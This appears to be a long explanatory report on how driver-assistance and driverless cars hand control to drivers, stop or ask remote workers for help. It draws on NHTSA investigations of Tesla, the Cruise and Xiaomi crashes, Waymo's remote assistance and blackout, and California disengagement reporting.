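The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes. NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

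The agency reported visibility and braking separately, but some drivers who had five seconds or more must also have braked late or not at all. If the 135 crashes are all among the 143, about 24 drivers braked at least a second before impact, and the response of 8 is unknown. Even if all 32 of these drivers were among the 59 who had five seconds or more, at least 27 of the 59 braked late or not at all.

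A driver can see a hazard before recognizing it as one. From 200 meters away, a stopped truck looks much like a moving one, and the driver may need another second or two to see how quickly the gap is closing. A hazard that is visible for five seconds therefore gives less than five seconds of usable warning, though ten seconds should be ample for anyone who is watching.

In one of these crashes, a fatal one in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. That is good evidence about what a driver could have done, but NHTSA did not mention any warnings from the car in its short account, so the system could have either missed the danger or handed over control late.

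The crashes on slippery roads seem closer to cases where the system missed the danger. The cars kept steering themselves at speed on wet roads, lost grip and generally left the lane almost at once. Even an attentive driver would have had little time to correct the skid, so the system would have needed to slow down or refuse to operate before the car lost grip. NHTSA did not report whether the software estimated how slippery the road was.

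The accidental switch-offs most resemble a handover to an unready driver, although the system did not start the transfer. Turning the wheel hard enough canceled Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering, and the driver had taken over without knowing it. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after Autosteer was off. Attention to the road would have helped, but so would a design that made the change of control obvious.

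### Tesla's recall and what followed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 and changed their software over the air. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It stressed that the driver of a Level 2 car is its operator and must keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis and said it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

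Tesla is right about the driver's role at Level 2, but NHTSA holds that misuse can still point to a defect if the manufacturer could have foreseen it from the design. The agency compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and found that Autopilot combined unusually weak checks on the driver with unusually permissive operation. In the other cars it tested, lane centering paused when the driver adjusted the steering and resumed afterward, whereas Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The comparison is persuasive about the design, but NHTSA based it on inspections and the circumstances of crashes rather than a simple comparison of crash rates.

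Nearly all of the remedy concerned the driver. Tesla enlarged the attentiveness warning on two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an optional setting that turns off cruise control along with Autosteer when the driver steers by accident, so that the car slows noticeably. This setting was off by default in cars already on the road.

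These changes were meant to keep drivers attentive enough to notice a parked fire truck when the software did not. They would not help the software detect the truck. Keeping drivers attentive is a reasonable aim for a Level 2 system, but success depends on how well the car can measure attention.

When NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved slippery roads and five followed an accidental switch-off. The agency's test center also covered the cabin camera and could not identify any difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Tesla had released a separate update to reduce hydroplaning crashes, and NHTSA asked why the recall did not include it.

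Twenty crashes in just over four months show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types of crash. Determining whether it made crashes rarer would require the number of miles driven with and without it. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had installed the remedy in 98.8% of the recalled cars by January 2026, but this measures only how many cars had received the software.

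### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

A later NHTSA investigation is about recognizing when a handover is necessary. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance systems and relying on cameras alone. It also added the degradation detection system mentioned earlier, which is supposed to warn the driver when camera visibility is too poor.

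NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

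The nine crashes include missed dangers, late handovers or both, but NHTSA has not published a count of each. A car's software can fail to recognize the poor visibility, the vehicle hidden by it, or both. If it recognizes the poor visibility, it can slow down or ask the driver to take over without having detected any vehicle. If it misses both, nothing triggers either response. The findings also reveal little about whether the drivers were ready to take over, because an alert immediately before impact does not test that.

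Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This implies that it would have made no difference to the other six.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening file, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated detection system as well as the original and lists six more recent incidents to examine. The agency believes its crash count may be too low for part of the period, because Tesla described limits in how it labels its data.

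### Breaking a handover into measurable intervals

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one of them, NHTSA asked how long each step of a handover takes, from when fog, dust or glare comes into view, through the software's recognition of it and the alert to the driver, to when the system switches off. NHTSA also asked how long the software takes to decide whether to keep driving, and whether the car brakes or steers before it gives up control.

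The table applies these steps to an invented example in which a car travels at 108 km/h toward a stationary truck inside a dust cloud. The dust comes into view when the car is 240 meters from the truck.

| Interval | Time | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| From the dust coming into view to recognition by the software | 5.0 s | 150 m |
| From recognition to the alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| From the alert to disengagement | 1.5 s | 45 m |
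| From disengagement to impact | 1.0 s | 30 m |

The driver hears the alert 75 meters from the truck and, on the earlier assumptions, needs about 100 meters to stop. Removing the half-second delay before the alert would leave 90 meters, which is still too few. If the software recognized the dust after two seconds instead of five, the alert would come 165 meters from the truck and the driver could stop about 65 meters short of it. The car might even be able to stop without the driver, since braking at only 3 meters per second squared from the moment it recognized the dust would take 150 of the remaining 180 meters.

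In this example, slow recognition causes most of the delay. In another car, recognition might be quick and the alert slow, and engineers would have to work on a different part of the system. Investigators cannot tell these cases apart if the crash file contains only the time of disengagement.

If the software never recognizes the dust, the first interval has no end, and an average of the recorded recognition times would leave out the worst cases. NHTSA deals with this by asking separately which conditions the system cannot recognize.

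The agency also asked what level of confidence triggers each alert, and how often the detection software was right, raised a false alarm or missed a real problem. Another question was about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime annoys drivers less when it is unnecessary, but they may also take longer to notice it. Drivers gained 1.41 seconds from a sound in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which would be more than half of the time between the alert and the impact in the example above.

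NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real hazards. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If needless slowing is usually harmless, Tesla could set a more cautious threshold in fog and glare without adding much danger. But the inquiry was not specifically about poor visibility, and a sudden stop is more dangerous in fog.

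### Tesla's position on visibility, and the state of the case

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a software technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim and asked which software versions and cars use the technique. It also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

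Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have publicly described few limits on FSD. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla adds in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each of 15 such examples is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. The answers could matter to handovers because a driver who believes the car can cope with fog has less reason to prepare to take over in it.

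Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until September 23 to complete eight of them, including those about individual crashes, false alarms and the design of the alerts. The answer to the question about intervals was still due on August 12. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced an outcome.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

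A crash in China has a more detailed public timeline than any of the Tesla crashes above. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric sedan hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Road works had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic to the other side. The car had been using Xiaomi's highway driver-assistance system. Three days later, Xiaomi published these times from the car's data.

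| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The driver presses the brake pedal 38% of the way |
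| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

Xiaomi put the last known speed before the impact at about 97 km/h. On these figures, the handover was late, because the system recognized an obstacle, warned the driver and started to brake only about two to four seconds before the collision. The times are in whole seconds, so the true interval could have been anything from just over one second to just under five.

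At 116 km/h, a car covers about 64 meters in two seconds and 129 meters in four. A driver who reacted in one second and then braked at 8 meters per second squared would need about 97 meters to stop. Such a driver might have avoided the barrier with four seconds' warning, but braking could not have prevented the crash with only two, though harder braking would have reduced its force.

The evidence that the driver was unready is weaker. The two earlier warnings suggest that the driver's attention lapsed about 16 and 8 minutes before the crash, but they do not show what the driver was doing just before it. The driver took over less than two seconds after the obstacle warning, which is about normal for a Level 2 takeover. The driver may have braked only partially because of surprise, confusion about the diversion, or an attempt to steer around the barrier.

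This classification depends on data that the manufacturer selected and published, so it is less reliable than one based on an independent review of the full logs. The timeline's final sequence also starts with the warning. To find out why the warning came so late, investigators would need to know when the barrier, and any signs or cones before it, first came within range of the car's sensors.

### The handovers that worked

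Crash files include only crashes, so they cannot show how often handovers fail. They can also overstate how often drivers are inattentive. Suppose Level 2 cars approach stopped vehicles 10,000 times without detecting them, and the driver is inattentive in 200 of these cases. If half of the inattentive drivers crash, and 22 of the 9,800 attentive ones do, 82% of the crashes involve an inattentive driver, even though only 2% of the drivers were inattentive.

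For the same reason, the 82% of drivers in EA22002 who braked late or not at all cannot be used to estimate how many Autopilot users watch the road. Drivers who noticed a fire truck and braked in time did not crash, so NHTSA had nothing to investigate. Some crashes are also missing, because Tesla's cars mostly send crash data when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

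Late alerts may also be more common than the crashes suggest. A car might give its driver one second's notice in fog a thousand times, with the road empty almost every time. The crash file would include only the alert that preceded a crash, so engineers could not tell from it whether one second's notice leads to a crash one time in ten or one time in ten thousand.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's July letter would fill part of this gap. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could be used to calculate crashes per mile. But it asked for the number of poor-visibility alerts only on drives that ended in a crash. Estimating how often drivers recover from a late alert would also require the number of alerts on drives without a crash, and a record of what the driver did after each alert.

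## When no driver is on board: stopping or asking for remote help

A Level 4 car with an empty driver's seat cannot hand over control to someone inside it. If its software fails or meets a situation it cannot resolve, the car must stop, ask a remote worker for advice, or both. A stationary car cannot run into anything, but it may have stopped for no good reason, stopped in the wrong way, or come to rest where it endangers other people.

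In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Cruise, formerly General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability the car still had (Cruise, 2024).

| Degraded state | What the car has lost | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing it needs for driving | Works until the end of the day, then goes for service |
| 2 | Part of a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot |
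| 3 | Some driving performance | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | All of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

As a car loses ability, it has to stop sooner and has less choice about where. Even in the worst state, a Cruise car was supposed to brake under control.

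### Pony.ai: a false alarm without a controlled stop

On October 28, 2021, a test car from Pony.ai, a developer of driverless taxis, crashed in Fremont, California, after a harmless rounding error caused its software to shut down. NHTSA recorded that the car was in driverless mode. Computers store most fractions approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ by a tiny amount. According to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), a diagnostic check wrongly flagged such a difference as a mismatch in the car's location and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt.

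The software did not need to give up control, but a false alarm does not have to cause a crash. If the car had braked in its lane with its hazard lights on, the mistake might have caused only a short delay. Instead, the shutdown left the car uncontrolled for two and a half seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels almost 28 meters.

Pony.ai corrected the check that evening and updated all three affected cars the next day. This was the only remedy it reported. It should prevent the same false alarm but would not help a car whose software shut down because of a real fault. California has since addressed that case by requiring companies to describe how a driverless car will come to a controlled stop if a failure prevents it from reaching a minimal risk condition, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*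 (2026).

### Why the Cruise car moved again

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to reach a better place to stop. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car moved after stopping. Exponent reconstructed the timing of the crash from the car's data and video.

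| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops, for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 s | It begins to move forward, later reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation puts the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
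| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, and a stop in the outermost lane, which can require it to move. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, and the software determined this from the tracked object's position just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, pointing toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one, and chose the stop in the outermost lane.

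The car was already in the outermost lane. But its software's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and the car drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have detected a problem. The software misjudged where the pedestrian was. Its failure to recognize her as a person did not cause the movement, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

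This was the wrong fallback. Ending normal driving after the collision was correct, but the car should have stayed still. Wheel slip caused by the pedestrian's body eventually stopped it. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a "minimal risk condition", despite its name, does not have to minimize risk. The outcome was also worse because the car did not wait for remote advice. Cruise's remote workers connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote advice after a collision and not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it.

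A car waiting in a traffic lane is also a hazard. Suppose that after 1 in 50 collisions with a person or an unidentified object, someone is trapped under the car and moving it would seriously injure them, while waiting 30 seconds on a city street leads to another serious crash 1 time in 10,000. Moving at once is then 200 times as dangerous as waiting. These figures are invented, but the margin is so large that waiting would still be safer even if they were badly wrong. The margin would be smaller on a freeway, where other vehicles approach much faster.

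Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the software could make a car try to pull out of traffic after a collision when it should have stayed still. California had suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, in part because of what Cruise had told officials about one such crash.

In a later crash in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph, hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. NTSB, the US board that investigates transportation accidents, reports that a remote worker called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb. The student walked to the curb and reported minor injuries. But Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision with or without a remote worker's confirmation. That is safe only if the car has correctly detected where the person is, which the Cruise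 car had not.

### Stops that endanger other people

A car can stop for a good reason, in a controlled way, and still do harm by blocking the road. In a January 2023 letter quoted by the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transportation authority described a series of 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped unexpectedly in traffic lanes, for anywhere from minutes to hours. Many of the reported stops were on downtown streets, transit routes and the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes. The authority thought most stops went unreported because they happened late at night and few people would think to call 911.

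In August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections. Activists also found that they could immobilize driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Any rule that makes a car stop whenever it is unsure has this weakness, because anyone who can confuse the car can use it to block a street.

Braking can also put the vehicle behind at risk. In a study of crashes at intersections, 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This doesn't show that the automated cars braked needlessly, because drivers also hit cars that have stopped correctly at a red light. But NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints about inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled the software.

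The people harmed by a badly placed stop are usually outside the car, so a company that counted only the danger to its own passengers would make its cars stop too readily. In the earlier inequality, q × C has to include harm to a driver who runs into the stationary car and to a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it. A 2024 California law shortens some of these stops by letting emergency officials move a driverless car. Officials can also send a company an electronic message telling it to keep its cars out of an area.

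### What happens when a car asks for help

Remote assistance is another option when a car's software is uncertain whether to continue. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they use it. All seven replied by letter over the following weeks, including Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks.

According to Waymo's letter, the car's software asks for remote help when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently continue alone. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free worker whom the company has certified for that type of question, rather than having workers watch particular cars.

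The worker then looks at the scene. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, workers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see the software's planned next move. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car or whether it needs cleaning. For harder ones, the worker may draw a path around an obstacle. At May Mobility, which runs shuttle services, workers can approve a maneuver the vehicle has proposed that falls outside its pre-approved behavior.

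While the worker considers the question, the car continues to drive itself. It may creep forward, stay still or resolve the problem on its own. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. If a reply arrives, the software decides whether to follow it. For example, a Waymo car can delay taking a suggested path because a cyclist is approaching. The worker then returns to the general pool to wait for the next request.

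If nobody replies, the vehicle needs another fallback. Aurora requires that a missing answer never affect the safety of its trucks, which would make a maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. Both fallbacks require the vehicle to have somewhere to go.

Some companies also allow limited remote driving. Tesla's workers can take direct control as a last resort once a car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a high-speed lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

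### How many workers, and how long a car waits

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet was driving more than four million miles and providing more than 400,000 rides a week. About half the workers were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only the US workers handle collisions and other emergencies.

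Waymo says a signal takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a worker at its US centers, and about 250 for centers abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives typical delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds at other companies and a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous.

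At 30 mph, a car covers about 3 meters in 250 milliseconds, which should matter little when the worker is just giving advice. Waymo says the average time from a request to an answer, including the worker's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". In ten seconds, the same car would cover 134 meters. The wait for a free worker can be even longer, and the published averages do not show how long the longest waits are.

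All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the number a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen as its software improved. The staffing figures suggest only a rough upper limit. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took a worker 30 seconds, 70 workers could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate could be close to that or far below it.

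The senator's office argues that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number is a poor measure of performance, because its cars send requests even when they could proceed and usually resolve the situation before a worker answers. That is reasonable, and a more informative figure would be the share of requests in which the car cannot continue, or changes its plan, because of the answer. But every request that reaches a worker takes up that worker's time, so the raw number matters a great deal for whether the company has enough staff.

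### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

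Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of a power outage, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. A backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

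By this account, the cars had a workable rule for dark signals, but the company had too few remote workers to answer their confirmation requests. A request causes little delay when one car meets a broken traffic light. When hundreds of cars meet dark signals at the same time, each request lengthens the wait for all the others.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. A company has 600 cars on the road and 10 remote workers. Each answer takes 30 seconds on average, so the workers can give 20 answers a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once an hour, or 10 requests a minute in total. By the standard formula for such a queue, 96% of requests reach a free worker at once, and the average wait is a fifth of a second. If the cars ask independently, 30 or more requests will arrive in the same minute only about once in seven and a half years. Judging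 by its records, the company would seem to have plenty of staff.

Then the power fails in a third of the city, and 200 cars ask for confirmation at every dark signal they reach. Each car drives for two minutes between these signals. The workers need ten minutes to answer all 200 cars once, so each car waits eight minutes at each signal. At any moment, about 160 of the 200 cars are stopped at an intersection. Requests from the rest of the fleet would make the wait longer.

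| Response by the company | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|
| No change | 8 minutes |
| Twice as many workers | 3 minutes |
| Cars ask at one dark signal in ten | About 30 seconds |

Doubling the staff would leave long delays, while changing the cars' threshold would almost eliminate them. With the new threshold, the cars would cross nine out of ten dark signals without confirmation, which makes sense only if they handle four-way stops well. The queue rule from Saketos and colleagues would make this adjustment automatically, which a fixed threshold cannot do even if it works well on ordinary days.

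During the outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company then began updating the whole fleet's software to give cars more information about regional power failures. A car with that information has less need to request remote help at each dark signal. Zoox said in its letter to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and can put fewer robotaxis into service, call in more staff or transfer requests to another center.

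Crossing 7,000 dark signals is good evidence that the cars could usually cope. Calculating how often they failed would also require the number of cars that got stuck and how long each waited. The outage was a fairly mild test, because the cars could still reach the remote workers. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could knock out mobile networks and block the places where cars would normally pull over.

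### A school bus and a wrong answer

A remote worker can also make a car's decision worse. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars' software after Texas officials reported that the cars had broken this law at least 19 times that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the faulty software could let cars drive on after slowing down or stopping for a bus. Waymo had updated the software on November 17 and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

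On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a request that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

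The car had stopped correctly and sent a sensible question to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Senator Markey's office has asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driver's license played a part. The worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot explain this mistake.

The companies say that their software can reject bad advice, but this car did not. How much weight should it have given to the answer? Suppose the car's software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a "No" is

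(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

With these invented figures, there is still almost a one in three chance that children are crossing while the bus's signals are active. The car should stay where it is, since waiting does very little harm and passing could kill a child. A second, independent "No" would lower the probability to about 2%. In practice, two workers looking at the same unclear image could easily make the same mistake, so the car would do better to wait until it detects that the bus has folded in its stop arms.

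Austin's school district has reported thousands of such violations this school year, and officials say human drivers committed the vast majority, according to School Bus Fleet. Human drivers also account for the vast majority of traffic, so judging whether Waymo's cars do better would require knowing how often each group encountered a stopped school bus.

### Closed roads and a police roadblock

Other failures in 2026 involved cars that kept driving when they should have stopped or asked for remote help. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

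In another incident, a Waymo car on a California freeway came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which a highway patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights flashing to hold back traffic, often so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the car tried to drive past, but the patrol held it back. A human driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock will usually slow down and stay behind the police car.

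California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, citing the roadblock and its cars' behavior around closed lanes and construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. On November 20, it issued another recall, which covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where police officers or city workers direct traffic by hand. The remedy is a software update.

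Remote assistance offers little protection against this type of error. A Waymo worker sees a car's surroundings only after the car sends a request, and the car sends one only if its software finds the situation ambiguous. The road beyond a rolling roadblock is empty and in good condition, so the software may have found little ambiguity. Hiring more remote workers would not help in such a case. The car needs a way to recognize when the normal rules no longer apply, such as a detector for police cars driving in unusual ways or up-to-date information about closures.

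Workers could instead watch every car continuously, but a fleet of thousands would need far more than 70 of them. They might also lose concentration, as drivers supervising Level 2 systems do.

Reducing one type of error could make the other more common. After the power cut, Waymo had good reason to make its cars request remote help less often at dark signals. But police also directed traffic by hand at some intersections during that outage, and the November recall concerned that situation. There is no evidence that the earlier update caused the later problem, but a car that crosses dark intersections without requesting help must be able to detect a police officer there.

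A freeway ban is a cruder threshold because it keeps the cars off a whole type of road, however confident their software is. It prevents errors at freeway closures but also rules out many trips that would have gone well. That can be a sensible trade-off while the company corrects the software. Until April 2026, California's motor vehicle department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Its new rules also allow narrower restrictions, such as limits on road types, weather, hours or the number of cars.

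### Waymo's injury record

In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) describes a later Waymo analysis, which covered more than 270 million miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes. The second figure includes less serious injuries, so the lower percentage does not mean the cars have become less safe.

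Waymo made both comparisons itself, and the results depend on how well it matched its cars' routes with those of human drivers. But the differences are too large for modest matching errors to remove. On these figures, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers because of the incidents in Austin or on the freeways would probably lead to more injuries.

The comparisons are much weaker evidence of how well the cars choose when to stop or ask for help. They cover all driving, most of which doesn't involve that choice, and they count only crashes. The car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, and a car that holds up an ambulance may harm a patient without touching another vehicle. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still use the wrong threshold at a school bus or a closed ramp.

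## What a disengagement report counts, and what it can show

A disengagement happens when a car hands over control or a person takes over. Injury records leave out disengagements that no crash followed. California required companies testing automated vehicles in the state to report their disengagements each year from 2014 until it replaced the requirement in 2026. Journalists, researchers and sometimes the companies themselves divided the number of disengagements by the miles driven and used the result as a safety score.

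### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure in the technology is detected or when safe operation requires the test driver to take manual control immediately. For a car with no driver, the definition covers deactivations required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The company had to report the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger began the disengagement. It also had to report each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode on public roads.

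Only companies with testing permits had to report. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists what the reports leave out: private roads, other states, simulation, systems below Level 3, and all driving under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer its technology commercially. The amount of driving excluded under deployment permits became very large. Waymo logged 3,346,708 test miles in California in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, a consumer advocacy group. By early 2026, its whole fleet was driving more than that every week.

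The number of disengagements a company reports depends heavily on how it reads the word "requires". In its report for the year to November 2016, Waymo (2016) explained that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, which produced thousands of disengagements a year, of which it reported 124. It quoted the California DMV's own explanation that the definition should keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". Ten years later, the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* described the same requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The text of the rule supports Waymo's reading, but since the DMV described its own rule in such different ways, companies could easily have disagreed about it too.

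### The software's threshold and the driver's threshold

The software starts a disengagement when something it measures crosses its threshold, so these events directly show when it hands over control. A disengagement started by the test driver shows how much risk the driver would accept under the company's instructions. When the driver took over, the software may have been about to make a mistake or may have been handling the situation well.

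Test drivers begin most reported disengagements. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), an analysis of the reports for the US Department of Transportation, found that the software began 937 of the 8,216 disengagements in 2022 and 1,087 of the 6,562 in 2023, or about one in nine and one in six. A statewide disengagement rate therefore mostly measures the behavior of test drivers.

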